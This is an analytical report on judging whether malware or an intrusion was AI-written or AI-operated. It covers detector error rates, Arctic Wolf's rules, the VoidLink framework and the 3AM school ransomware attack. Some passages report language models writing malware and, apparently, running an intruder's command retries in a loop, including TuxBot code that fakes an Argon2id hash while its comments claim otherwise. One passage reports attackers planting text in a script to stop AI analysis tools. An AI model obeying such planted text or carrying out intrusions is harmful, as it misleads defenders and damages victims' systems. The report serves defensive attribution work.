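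Some text survives compilation because the program needs it. For example, the logging messages that record what a program is doing may remain readable. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, discussed this in the interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). Kaye looks for messages that all have the same structure, with good spelling and grammar, and sometimes emojis. But people also write code with these features, and Kaye had not knowingly analysed any malware written entirely by AI while at HUMAN Security.

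Caliskan and colleagues found that an individual programmer's style can survive compilation. However, the differences between human-written and AI-written code may not. Decompiled code would also differ from the ordinary source code used to train a detector, because a decompiler, which reconstructs rough source code from a compiled program, generates its own names and layout.

Obfuscation makes code hard to read without changing what it does. When Tihanyi and colleagues used a light form that shortens names, their own classifier's accuracy with 20 models fell from 86 to 84 per cent. When they obfuscated programs more heavily and then partly reversed it with a tool, accuracy was 80 per cent. These losses are small, but the reported training times suggest that the researchers trained a new classifier for each form of the code. If so, an analyst would need to know how a program had been processed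 and have examples processed the same way.

Accuracy was lower on heavily obfuscated code that nobody had cleaned up, which the researchers attribute to the extra tokens that obfuscation adds. A classifier limited to 512 tokens processes a smaller share of a program when obfuscation makes it several times longer.

A model can also write obfuscation code, so the authorship of that code is a separate question. Kaye said it isn't easy to tell whether an unusual technique came from the malware's author or from AI.

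### No test on malware of known origin

Apparently, no one has published a test of an AI-or-human classifier on malware whose origin is known. Rules like Arctic Wolf's have sorted real malware by signs of AI authorship, but nobody can calculate their false positive rate without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each file.

The closest work seems to be *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), which compares the text of malware written by language models with that of real samples and runs the programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. The AI-written malware often differed from the real samples in its text but still behaved as intended. This suggests that behavioural detection could catch it even where text matching fails. However, the study was designed to test how well models can reproduce malware rather than to measure a classifier's error rate.

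A good test of these classifiers on malware would be difficult to design. Researchers can be sure that malware is AI-written if they generate it themselves, but criminals may use other models and edit the results. Researchers can be fairly sure that malware is human-written if it predates the first models that could write working programs. But then all the human-written examples would be old and all the AI-written ones new. A classifier could do well by recognising outdated libraries and techniques, and it would fail on malware that a person wrote last month.

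The false positive rate on malware will remain unknown until someone runs such a test. Results from the contest and research code in the benchmarks can't establish it, because the rate varied so much even between those two kinds of code.

### What planted signs do to a result

The tests on altered code measure what happens when someone hides AI authorship. They don't cover cases where someone adds signs of AI authorship to human-written code. The following example shows how much this could matter, using illustrative figures that don't describe any real detector.

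Suppose a company examines 10,000 malware files, of which 1,000 are AI-written. Its classifier flags 900 of the AI-written files (a detection rate of 90 per cent) and 450 of the 9,000 human-written ones (a false positive rate of 5 per cent), so 67 per cent of the flagged files are AI-written.

Now suppose that a fifth of the human-written files carry planted signs and the classifier flags 90 per cent of those. It still flags 5 per cent of the others. The overall false positive rate becomes

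0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%.

The classifier now flags 1,980 human-written files, and only 31 per cent of all flagged files are AI-written. If people who use AI also remove signs of it from their code, and the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, the classifier flags 500 AI-written files, which make up 20 per cent of all flagged files.

Dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong a flag is as evidence. It is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag an AI-written file than a human-written one. A ratio of 1 means the flag is no evidence either way.

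| Situation | Detection rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Flagged files that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| Signs removed | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Signs planted | 90% | 22% | 4.1 | 31% |
| Signs planted and removed | 50% | 22% | 2.3 | 20% |

An analyst multiplies the ratio by the odds before the test to get the odds after it. With a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds that a file is AI-written are 1 to 9. A ratio of 18 changes them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the 67 per cent in the table. Analysts who disagree about the base rate can apply the same ratio to different starting odds.

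Planting does more damage than removal in this example because the false positive rate was low to begin with. A better classifier wouldn't help much. Even one that never flagged ordinary human-written code would still flag the planted signs, so its false positive rate would be 18 per cent and the likelihood ratio would rise only from 4.1 to 5. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer raised the same problem.

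Planted signs would also distort any count of AI-written malware. The company would flag 28.8 per cent of its files. If it corrected for errors using the original detection rate of 90 per cent and false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it would estimate that 28 per cent of the files were AI-written, although the true share is 10 per cent.

The share of human-written malware that carries planted signs is probably far below a fifth, though nobody has measured it. If it were only 1 per cent, the ratio would be about 15, and the company could almost ignore the problem when counting. But the average for all malware may be a poor guide to a single important attack, because an attacker who expects a careful investigation has more reason to plant evidence.

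Some published results give low ratios even when no evidence is planted. Chauhan and Nur's classifier caught 94 per cent of AI-written files in the test and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of human-written ones, a ratio of 3.9. For altered code in the Droid tests, Fast-DetectGPT's ratio was 3. GPTZero flagged 10 per cent of the altered files and 47 per cent of the human-written ones, a ratio of about 0.2, so if a file had to be one or the other, a flag would be evidence that a person wrote it.

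## Signs of AI authorship in collected malware

Security companies mostly look for signs of AI authorship in real malware by using analyst-written rules or having an analyst read the code. Arctic Wolf, Palo Alto Networks, Huntress and the other companies whose findings follow sell security products or services, so they gain if customers believe both that AI-written malware is common and that a good product will stop it.

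### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections with YARA rules, which describe patterns for a program to look for in files. The rules matched 22,331 different files between February 2025 and February 2026. Analysts write YARA rules themselves, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples. For instance, an analyst who has noticed that models often put emoji in code can write a rule that looks for emoji.

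Arctic Wolf based its rules on signs such as tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji, and web citations accidentally copied into the code. Other rules targeted malware that contacts a language model while it runs.

| What the rule looked for | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Emoji in Windows batch files and similar scripts | 30% |
| Model-like Python code packaged as a program | 18% |
| Emoji in any other kind of code | 9% |
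| Code that contacts a language model while running | 8% |
| Access keys for AI services | 7% |
| Leftover model text, such as disclaimers | 5% |
| Batch files with more comments than code | 5% |
| Remote-control programs with signs of AI authorship | 4% |
| Model-like malware for Linux and cloud servers | 3% |
| PowerShell in the style of WormGPT, a model sold to criminals | 1% |

The shares of matches add up to 90 per cent, and Arctic Wolf doesn't explain the rest. The two emoji rules produced 39 per cent of the matches. Another 15 per cent came from the rules about contacting a model and holding access keys. These features aren't really signs of AI authorship, because a person can write a program that uses a language model.

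Signature-based antivirus products, which compare files with known malware, did not detect 39 per cent of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company linked 1.4 per cent of the files, or about 310, to known espionage groups or criminals. It attributed most of the others to unknown or less skilled attackers.

Arctic Wolf's analysts also read 92 scripts by hand and found that the quality varied widely. Some Python scripts tried to load the password-stealing program Mimikatz as if it were a Python library, and crashed immediately. By contrast, NyxStealer, a password stealer that its developers sell as a service, had gone through six generations. Arctic Wolf thought the structure of its code came from a model and that the developers' refinements showed human judgment.

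### What the rules cannot count

The collection includes only files with at least one of the signs, so it can't show how much AI-written malware lacks them. It also can't show how many human-written files contain them, since Arctic Wolf reports no test on code known to be written by people. Arctic Wolf also doesn't say how many files the rules searched. If the rules wrongly matched one human-written file in a thousand, ten million such files would produce 10,000 matches, nearly half the total.

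Some of the files may not be malicious. Arctic Wolf thinks the 39 per cent that no antivirus product detected were new or designed to avoid detection, but harmless scripts would also go undetected. The company's description of its method doesn't explain how it checked these files.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* shows that unchecked AI labels can be unreliable. Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases tagged as involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026, and confirmed 34 as hostile. In another 25, harmless AI programming tools had set off behavioural detection, and the remaining 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. Arctic Wolf's files came from a different process, so these proportions don't apply to them.

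The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of authors, because one developer can release many versions of a program. Arctic Wolf describes 14 main clusters of malware families. It lists the role of AI in one of them, a batch-file loader called Somalifuscator, as "third-party obfuscation tooling", which isn't obviously a role for AI. It classes another, Nuclear YARA Trigger, as a tool for probing security products.

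Arctic Wolf links the volume of malware to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released on 20 January 2025. It counted 155 submissions in February 2025 and 1,441 in March, and called the increase a "dramatic step-change". But the count doesn't include any months before the release, so there is no baseline for comparison. After March, the monthly figure ranged from about 1,300 to 2,500 with no steady rise, and it was lower in February 2026 than in March 2025. The company warns that the monthly data is incomplete.

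### Signs that anyone can type

The evidence for DeepSeek in particular includes file names. More than half of the files in one hand-reviewed subset had names beginning with "deepseek_". Arctic Wolf chose files for manual review partly for their distinctive markers, so the proportion in the whole collection could be much lower.

One of these files, deepseek_rootkit, also used the DeepSeek name in its log messages and installation paths. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, but bugs prevented this program from doing that. The "rootkit" part of the name was therefore wrong, which is a reason not to rely on the "deepseek" part without further evidence.

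Arctic Wolf considers numbered citation markers one of its strongest signs. DeepSeek adds them when it searches the web, and a person writing code has no obvious reason to. The markers are a much more specific sign than emoji. But comments and file names are among the easiest evidence to plant, and they usually don't affect how a program runs. Unlike the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, a false comment may not contradict anything else in the program.

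Comments are more convincing evidence of AI authorship when the code supports them. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered the source code of TuxBot, a program for taking over routers, cameras and similar devices. Unit 42's analysis describes comments that seem to be a model's reasoning, with self-interruptions and references to "the user". In one part of the program, the comments describe the password protection as Argon2id, but another comment notes that the necessary library is missing. The code does use a weaker method, and it formats the result to look like Argon2id.

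The simplest explanation is that a model wrote this part of the malware and nobody checked it. Someone faking AI authorship would have had to produce the mistakes in the code as well as the comments.

Unit 42 also cites the fact that about 60 files carry the same warning, which says the code is only for education and authorised research. It believes the model added the warning as a safety disclaimer. The warning is weaker evidence, because people who publish hacking tools have long added similar ones.

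### One script from a real intrusion

On 3 June 2026 an intruder logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a PowerShell script that collected information about the network's users, computers and groups. Windows had logged the text of the script, so the security company Huntress could reconstruct it. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls the script "undeniably AI-generated".

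The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". Huntress thinks the attacker kept pasting error messages into a chat with a model until the script worked. The script contained an example server name that the attacker had not replaced. It had five ways of finding the server that manages the network, where Huntress would expect a person to choose one or two. It also printed messages in several colours and produced a neat web page summarising the stolen information, features that an intruder has little need for.

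Huntress considers the example server name the clearest evidence. It suggests the attacker copied the code without reading it closely, but not that a model wrote it. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security told Zorz in November 2026 that malware authors still use sample code from the internet and leave in placeholder names, such as "MyWindowClass". They may have copied the code by hand or got it from a model.

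The other signs could also come from a human author. People describe scripts they post online as fully working, and Huntress's own writer admits to liking colourful output. Someone could also have got all of these features by copying a polished script from a forum.

A model still seems the most likely author, since the unnecessary methods and the web page are typical of what a model adds without being asked. But "undeniably" is too strong. Mascellino (2026) reported AI authorship as fact in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* the day after Huntress published its analysis.

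Even if Huntress is right, the script was only one part of the attack. The intruder used existing programs to copy data and search for shared folders, and Huntress describes the overall method as familiar.

### Style compared with a development record

Two Sophos cases show that a record of development is much stronger evidence of AI authorship than a judgment about style. In the first, a ransomware attacker used a PowerShell command with comments explaining every step. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. Because the attacker had seemed competent until then, Sophos thought a model might have produced the crude program on request. But a careless person could have made the same mistake, and Sophos called the evidence circumstantial.

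In the second case, Sophos traced a custom remote-control program to a public code repository. Its commit history, a log of changes to the code, showed an account named "claude" working alongside one that Sophos linked to the attacker. There was also a planning document, and the log showed several days of additions, removals and renames.

People can alter commit histories, and an account name alone wouldn't prove much. But a forger would have needed to invent a believable history that matched the finished program. Sophos called this case the clearest in its data and said it required no analytical assessment.

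### What remains after compilation

Most of the signs above appear in source code. In scripts, Kaye looks for comments on every function, often in the same format. This is good practice in ordinary software, but Kaye wouldn't expect it from a malware author. Compilation removes comments, so an analyst with only the compiled version of TuxBot would not have seen its most revealing ones.

Group-IB, another security company, found emoji that had survived in four debugging messages in CHAR, a compiled backdoor that the Iranian group MuddyWater used in early 2026. Group-IB concluded that a model had probably written parts of the code. It also noted that Google had reported MuddyWater's use of Google's Gemini model to write malware, which makes the explanation more plausible.

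The emoji were in the code that handled one kind of command, so they are weak evidence of who wrote the rest. Group-IB linked the attacks to MuddyWater through similar malware, reused servers and familiar methods, and didn't need the emoji to do so. A log from one of the servers also showed that someone had tried to type the command "tmux" with the keyboard set to Persian.

The number of apps in an advertising fraud campaign may be another sign, and it doesn't depend on comments. Kaye reports that campaigns that used to involve tens of apps now involve hundreds, and that the apps look mass-produced. This fits Kaye's view that AI has made app content much easier to produce. But criminals could also mass-produce apps from a template, so the number of apps doesn't show whether AI wrote any particular one.

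### When skilled and unskilled attackers look alike

Arctic Wolf argues that AI-written code has the model's style, whether the user is a government spy or a minor criminal. Analysts used to tell such groups apart partly by their coding style, and this becomes harder if both use the same model.

The argument is plausible, but Arctic Wolf didn't test whether analysts confuse the groups more often. It also found patterns that still separated some of the groups. For example, the malware with Russian text was the most mature, while the malware with English text ranged from working password stealers to programs that could never run. The comments may have the model's style but still be written in the user's language.

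But the language in malware may also be planted or borrowed, as with Cloud Atlas's malware. Arctic Wolf had only medium confidence in its English and Chinese clusters.

Many people use the same model, so identifying it doesn't show who used it. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, said he had worked out exactly which model a government hacking group used, partly from the "egregious" use of emoji. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) doesn't name the group or the model.

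If Arctic Wolf is right about this, skilled groups could have produced more than the 1.4 per cent of files that the company linked to known groups. AI may have made other links harder to find. Skilled attackers may also be more likely to remove comments and emoji, so the rules would miss more of their work.

### Planted signs

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker planting signs of AI authorship to mislead investigators. The experiment by Flores and colleagues raised the possibility of AI-assisted false flags, but it used a model to copy another group's malware, not to make human-written malware look AI-written.

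The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted signs of AI authorship in malware. Arctic Wolf's rules would count a file with planted emoji like any other match. Investigators would probably need something from outside the file, such as a commit history or an informant, to discover the deception.

Some attackers plant text in malware for AI tools to read. In 2026 the security company ESET found that a Russia-aligned group had put text in a malicious script, apparently to make AI analysis tools stop before they reached the harmful code. ESET did not report that the attempt had worked against any product.

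### Unit 42's 405 samples

A large malware collection may contain few files that anyone has used in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that of 405 collected samples connected with AI, 12, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' computers. Palo Alto Networks' existing products raised alerts for all 12.

Most of the other samples were demonstrations of a technique. Many were set up to attack only the computer they ran on or a private network, and some demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could withdraw the money. Others came from companies testing their own defences, or were ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* gives the example of PromptLock, which attracted attention in 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware but turned out to be from an academic project.

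The 3 per cent figure is based on older data than the publication date suggests. Unit 42's data from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before the study came out. Unit 42 doesn't say when each of the 405 samples first appeared, but any that appeared after June 2025 could not have been among the 12. Recorded Future dates PromptLock, for instance, to late 2025. The data also overlaps with Arctic Wolf's study by only about five months.

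The 12 samples aren't a good measure of AI-written malware either, because Unit 42 also included malware that merely used an AI brand or came with AI-themed bait. Eight of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a type of ransomware that several researchers believe a model helped to write. (Unit 42 writes seven in the text but lists eight files, the number needed to make 12.) Unit 42 thinks seven builds in six days suggest AI assistance, but this is weak evidence because a programmer can rebuild a program several times a day after small changes.

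The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, appeared in more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application", but gives no evidence that a model wrote it.

Catching 12 out of 12 is encouraging, but 12 is a small sample. A product that misses 22 per cent of such files would still catch all 12 about one time in 20. The uncertainty is larger than that because eight of the files were versions of the same ransomware, and a product that catches one will probably catch the others. The researchers also searched only for files already on their list, so the result doesn't show how well the products detect AI-written malware that nobody has identified.

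### When the AI label matters

Defenders can usually stop a program without knowing who wrote it. Hutchins told Scholes that the industry adopted behavioural detection because attackers could already evade older antivirus products by changing a few bytes. Unit 42 says that AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs, and the sandbox tests in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* provide some support from outside the industry.

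Whether malware uses AI while it runs matters more than whether AI wrote it. Malware that uses AI may need access to an online service, so a defender can look for unexpected connections to that service or block them. If the program contains an access key, the service's owner may be able to cancel the key. Arctic Wolf's collection includes both this kind of malware and malware that a model may have written, although the two need different responses.

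Sophos gives a similar reason for using specific labels. It added four cases to its 34 confirmed ones. In 35 of these 38, attackers exploited AI brands or software, often with fake installers. Sophos advises customers to download AI software only from the real supplier, which helps against fake installers but not against malware that a model helped to write.

Knowing that broken malware was written with a model's help can also change how defenders judge it. TuxBot was only about 70 per cent functional, but Unit 42 repaired several features with a few requests to a model. The developer could presumably do the same, so defenders should expect a working version soon.

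For investigators, AI authorship matters most when they estimate an attacker's skill. Hutchins told Scholes in April 2026 that when he acted as a beginner, a model usually produced malware that didn't work. As an expert, he could use it to do his usual work a little faster. Newer models may help beginners more. If they do, an investigator who doesn't know that a model wrote a working program could overestimate the attacker's skill.

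## VoidLink, 2026: one developer with AI mistaken for a large team

In December 2025 the security company Check Point found a small group of unfamiliar Linux malware samples. They belonged to VoidLink, a framework for breaking into cloud servers and staying there unnoticed. It consisted of an implant that ran on the victim's computer, plugins that gave the implant new abilities, and a control server with a web dashboard.

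Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026, described VoidLink as far more advanced than typical Linux malware. The framework could recognise five cloud services, came with 37 plugins and adjusted its behaviour to the security products it found. Check Point credited it to "developers", in the plural, with strong skills in several programming languages and a deep knowledge of operating systems. The company thought the design and thorough documentation suggested a commercial product, or perhaps a framework built for one customer. The samples seemed to come from a Chinese-affiliated development environment. Check Point knew of no infections.

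Investigators have long treated the amount of work an attack required as a clue to its source, as Rid and Buchanan did with Stuxnet. A framework of VoidLink's size would normally have taken several people months to write.

### A plan for three teams

Check Point was also watching the servers behind the malware, and the developer had been careless with them. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), which followed on 20 January, describes a leak of source code and planning documents in Chinese. The plan divided the work among a Core Team, an Arsenal Team and a Backend Team, each using a different programming language. It was organised in sprints, short periods of work that each end with something usable, and covered more than 30 weeks. (The earliest document, dated 27 November 2025, gives 20 weeks, and Check Point doesn't explain the difference.)

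In Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, Check Point says it first believed that a "well-resourced organization" had developed VoidLink, possibly to sell it or use it for espionage. The documents seemed to confirm this.

But Check Point had seen the malware gain abilities much faster than the schedule allowed. A test report dated 4 December, one week after the earliest plan, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines, with 19 weeks of the 20-week schedule left. To write all of it that week, a team would have had to produce over 12,000 lines a day.

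Other leaked files suggested that the developer had used TRAE SOLO, the paid assistant in TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. TRAE SOLO can plan a project and write the code. TRAE automatically saves helper files as it works, and the developer had apparently copied these to a server along with the source code and left the directory open to anyone. Check Point also thought the planning documents looked like a model's work, because they were highly structured, consistently formatted and exceptionally detailed.

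Check Point concluded that a model wrote the plan and then most of the code, "likely" under one person's direction. According to Calcalist, the model planned a 30-week project for a human team and then did the work itself.

### What the development records establish

The estimate of how fast the work went depends on file dates, which a developer can change. Check Point says that by the end of that first week someone had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that keeps its own record of when files arrive, but no outside record confirms that the work began on 27 November. The developer also seems to have started from a small existing codebase, although Check Point thinks the model later rewrote all of it.

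The source code followed the leaked coding rules so closely that Check Point saw little room for doubt that the rules had guided it. This match links the code to the rules, but it doesn't show whether a model or a disciplined programmer followed them. Someone could also have had a model write the rules afterwards to describe finished code, though the file dates make that less likely.

Check Point then repeated the workflow. It gave a model in TRAE the leaked specifications and had it implement them one sprint at a time. The model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

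The experiment shows that a model could turn the plan into similar code, which makes Check Point's explanation believable, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the original. Both versions followed the same detailed specifications, which Check Point says left the model less room for interpretation. Human programmers working from the same documents might have produced something similar, but Check Point didn't test this. It also didn't publish a measure of the resemblance or say whether it completed the framework. The experiment started from a finished design, so it didn't test how quickly one person could produce that design.

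The case for AI authorship is still strong. The helper files show that the developer used an AI programming tool, and the rapid growth would be hard to explain without one. The evidence for a single developer is weaker, because Check Point published nothing that shows how many people used the tool. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware came from "what appears to be a single actor". By March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) was stating this as fact.

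### Signs in the program itself

Sysdig, a cloud security company, examined the malware and put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 per cent. Its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) appeared on 16 January, four days before Check Point published its new explanation. The digest's claim that AI involvement was "invisible" until the leak exposed it is therefore too strong.

Sysdig's evidence included identically formatted debugging messages, the placeholder name "John Doe", and a "_v3" label that it said was on every component. None of these is conclusive. Human programmers also use "John Doe", and a person might give all the plugins the same label because the plugins work with the third version of an interface. Two of the 35 plugins in Check Point's list lack the label. Sysdig doesn't explain how it arrived at 70 to 80 per cent.

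Sysdig was right to suspect AI, but it probably underestimated how much the model had done. It thought a skilled Chinese speaker had supplied the architecture and used AI for routine parts, such as debugging messages and response templates. The leaked records suggest that the model also wrote the architecture documents and most of the code.

Rhys Downing of the security company Ontinue examined the implant in February, when the leak was already public. Downing reports in *VoidLink* that the program labelled its start-up steps as numbered phases but had no Phase 7 and two different functions called Phase 5. Downing thought a model had written the code in response to separate requests and that nobody had checked the result carefully. This is plausible, though people also misnumber steps when they edit a program in a hurry.

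Downing called the file a "production binary" and argued that professionals would have removed the debugging material. But the same file is on Check Point's list of samples from January, and Check Point had concluded from such material that many of the samples were unfinished. If this file was one of them, the debugging material is little evidence of how carefully the developer would have checked a final version.

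The analysts often drew different conclusions from the same kind of evidence.

| Evidence | One interpretation | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough documentation | A commercial product (Check Point, 13 January) | A model's output (Check Point, 20 January) |
| Debugging material left in the program | An unfinished build (Check Point) | AI-written code with little human review (Downing) |
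| Technical comments in Chinese | A native speaker with real expertise (Sysdig) | A model explaining its work (Elastic) |
| Ten successive versions of one component | A person testing and fixing it (Elastic) | A model trying one approach after another (Elastic) |

The last two rows draw on Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, a March 2026 analysis of leaked source code for the framework's rootkit.

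Code quality was a poor guide to authorship. Check Point admired the architecture and inferred a large team, while Downing found careless labelling and inferred a model with little supervision. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a program can have a good overall design and untidy details. But neither shows how many people worked on it, since one person using a model can produce well-organised code and a large team can release careless code.

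### Earlier versions and possible victims

Later research supports the finding that AI wrote much of VoidLink but raises doubts about the claim that it went from idea to working malware in a week.

In February Cisco Talos reported several victims from as early as September 2025, two months before the earliest leaked plan. Talos believes the attackers were then using version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0, so it says the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But if Talos is right, the developer already had a working version before that week in November, and the one-week figure is the time it took to rebuild the malware.

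Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* puts the development that Check Point observed at four weeks, while Talos cites a reported timeline of around two months. These figures may cover different periods. Check Point's "less than a week" is only the time to the first working version, and the developer kept adding to the framework after that.

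Talos also says, without giving a reason, that development "seems to be split into teams". Talos knew that the developer had planned the code with an AI tool, so it may have been relying on the plan that had already misled Check Point. Or it may have had separate evidence, which would cast doubt on there being a single developer. Talos does agree that a small team would have struggled to work this fast without AI.

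Elastic doesn't say where its leaked files came from, so they may overlap with the ones Check Point found. Elastic linked its files to the same Chinese-speaking developer by the language of the comments and the use of Alibaba's cloud service, but many people fit both. A much more specific link is a server address in the files, which Downing also found in the implant and Sysdig found in the small program that starts the infection.

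The files held at least four generations of the rootkit, with numbered lists of fixes and with comments explaining very simple steps. Elastic thought these came from repeated exchanges with a model. It also found versions built for particular Linux systems and concluded that the rootkit was "clearly not a pure LLM creation". It thought a person set the requirements and tested the results while the model wrote and corrected the code. Elastic doesn't date the generations, so they don't show whether work began before November.

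The companies also disagree about how much the developer knew. Sysdig saw deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Elastic thinks someone who understands the concepts could now use a model to produce a kernel rootkit they couldn't program alone. It's hard to settle this from the code, because a model may have supplied the knowledge that Sysdig attributed to a person.

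Nobody has publicly named the developer. Talos uses the name UAT-9921 for the group that used VoidLink and believes, with medium confidence, that the group has been active since at least 2019. The group had the source code of some components, which suggests a close connection to whoever made them, but Talos doesn't know how separate the developers and users were. It also can't rule out that the apparent attacks were exercises the targets had agreed to. The development records help explain how VoidLink was made, but they don't show who is responsible for its use.

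### Misleading evidence that nobody planted

The plan was a working document for the model to follow, and Check Point saw it only because of the developer's mistakes. It misled Check Point because a schedule for three teams normally means that three teams exist. Nothing published suggests that the developer wanted it to deceive anyone. VoidLink was therefore not a false flag, since nobody forged the plan, borrowed it from another group or used it to claim a false identity.

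Check Point uncovered the mistake in much the same way as Kaspersky exposed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer. Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program, and Check Point compared the schedule with the malware's actual growth. In both cases, two pieces of evidence that should have agreed contradicted each other. An investigator who looked only for signs of deception might have missed the problem with VoidLink, because nobody was trying to deceive. Comparing pieces of evidence doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it can expose a planted indicator or an honest document that investigators have misunderstood.

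Check Point could see when new features appeared in the samples, but not when they were written, so a team releasing a backlog of finished work would also seem to be developing very quickly. The helper files make this less likely because they provide a specific explanation for the speed.

Like the commit history in Sophos's case, these records were more informative than the style of the finished code. They covered the planning, the coding rules and the test results, and investigators could check them against one another. They also matched the malware's observed growth, which makes forgery unlikely. A few helper files alone would be much weaker evidence.

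Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only through a rare view of the developer's environment. That left a question it called "deeply unsettling", namely how many other sophisticated frameworks AI had built without leaving records of how they were made. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total, as it is with false flags.

In the March digest, Check Point recommends making AI involvement a "default working assumption" even without visible signs of it. This is useful advice for estimating the size of an attacker's organisation, since analysts should no longer infer a large team from a large, well-built program. It would be a bad rule for counting AI-written malware, because assuming that unexplained samples were AI-written would produce a high count whether or not the assumption was true.

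## The 3AM intrusion, 2026: judging whether an AI ran the attack

In September 2026 an intruder spent ten days in the network of a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines with ransomware from 3AM, a service that works through affiliates. Baciu, who investigated the attack for Bitdefender, concluded that a person did some of the work and a language model did the rest.

The intruder worked mainly with tools built into Windows and a few that anyone can download, so the VoidLink investigators' question of how someone had made a program hardly arose here. Bitdefender's evidence for AI came from the commands the intruder sent and the time between them.

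Bitdefender could not work out how the intruder first got in. According to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), the first recorded activity was on 10 September, when the intruder stole passwords from the schools' backup system. Over the next few days the intruder tried to reach other machines, created two administrator accounts and copied 40 finance-related files. On 19 September the intruder took about three hours to link three domains (networks with their own user accounts), so that an account from one would work in the others. This gave the intruder access to 50 machines.

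### The timing of the retries

On 13 September the intruder ran a PowerShell command, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. The intruder changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and 47 seconds after that switched from PowerShell to wmic, an older Windows tool for the same purpose, with a completely rewritten command.

Each of the nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whatever the size of the change. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. The commands before the retries were simpler and came 2 to 16 minutes apart.

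A person typing commands should take longer to rewrite one than to make a small edit, whereas a model can write a longer command in a few extra seconds. Baciu therefore thinks a model was handling the retries through an "agentic loop", a program that sends each result to a model and runs the command that comes back. The longer gaps suggest to him that a person was reading the output and choosing the next task.

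The commands also looked like a model's work. One call to Veeam, the schools' backup software, used a port and a login method that don't match Veeam's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual. Other signs were numbered revisions of the same script, self-labelled output, and files whose only purpose was to confirm that a step had worked.

### A person working alone

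Someone working without AI would also retry a failed command faster than start a new task, because a retry needs less thought. The difference between seconds and minutes is therefore weak evidence of two separate workers, and the speed of the complete rewrite is better evidence.

A person might have managed even the rewrite in 47 seconds. At 40 words a minute, a common typing speed, that is enough time to type about 160 characters, or about 310 at twice that speed. An experienced attacker who already knew the wmic command could have typed a short one in that time, but they would also have needed to read the error and decide to switch tools.

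The unchanged retry makes this less likely. It required no new writing but still took 41 seconds, so much of the delay must have come from something else, such as waiting for a result. If that part was the same each time, the complete rewrite added only six seconds. But this is a single comparison, and a person might have spent the 41 seconds looking for a mistake before trying again.

Nine retries are also too few to show that the delay was unrelated to the size of the change. With so few, a correlation has to be at least about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in four. The upper limit of 101 seconds is more informative, because none of the retries took very long, however much the command changed.

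Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, went further than Bitdefender in claiming that only AI agents could have analysed the errors and changed the settings so quickly. Baciu wrote that a person would be expected to take "noticeably longer", a claim that is easier to defend.

### A prepared script

A script with several alternatives written in advance could also switch tools quickly, and the delay wouldn't depend on how different the next command was. PowerShell and wmic are an obvious pair to include, since both can send commands to the same part of Windows. An attacker could also paste in prepared alternatives one at a time from a file.

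But a script's writer can only prepare for failures they foresee. If each new command dealt with the particular error before it, a fixed list of commands is unlikely to have produced them. Baciu describes the intruder as a model reading each result and trying something different. The numbered revisions also suggest that a person or a model was rewriting scripts during the attack. A simple script could easily have produced the unchanged retry, the only step that didn't require reading the previous result.

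### A person pasting from a chatbot

The timing fits just as well if a person copied each error into a chatbot and pasted the answer back. The model would still write the commands, so a complete rewrite would take about as long as a small edit, and 40 seconds is enough time to copy text in both directions. The numbered revisions and the mistake in the Veeam call would also look the same.

Bitdefender says it cannot rule this out. It had no access to the machine the intruder worked from, so it could not determine which model the intruder used, whether the model ran locally or remotely, or whether a person was passing instructions and results between the model and the victim's network.

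Someone who pastes every command can stop any of them, so they have more control than someone who starts a loop and may not see the commands until later. The attack fits Bitdefender's "AI-operated" category more clearly if there was a loop, but the 3AM affiliate is responsible either way.

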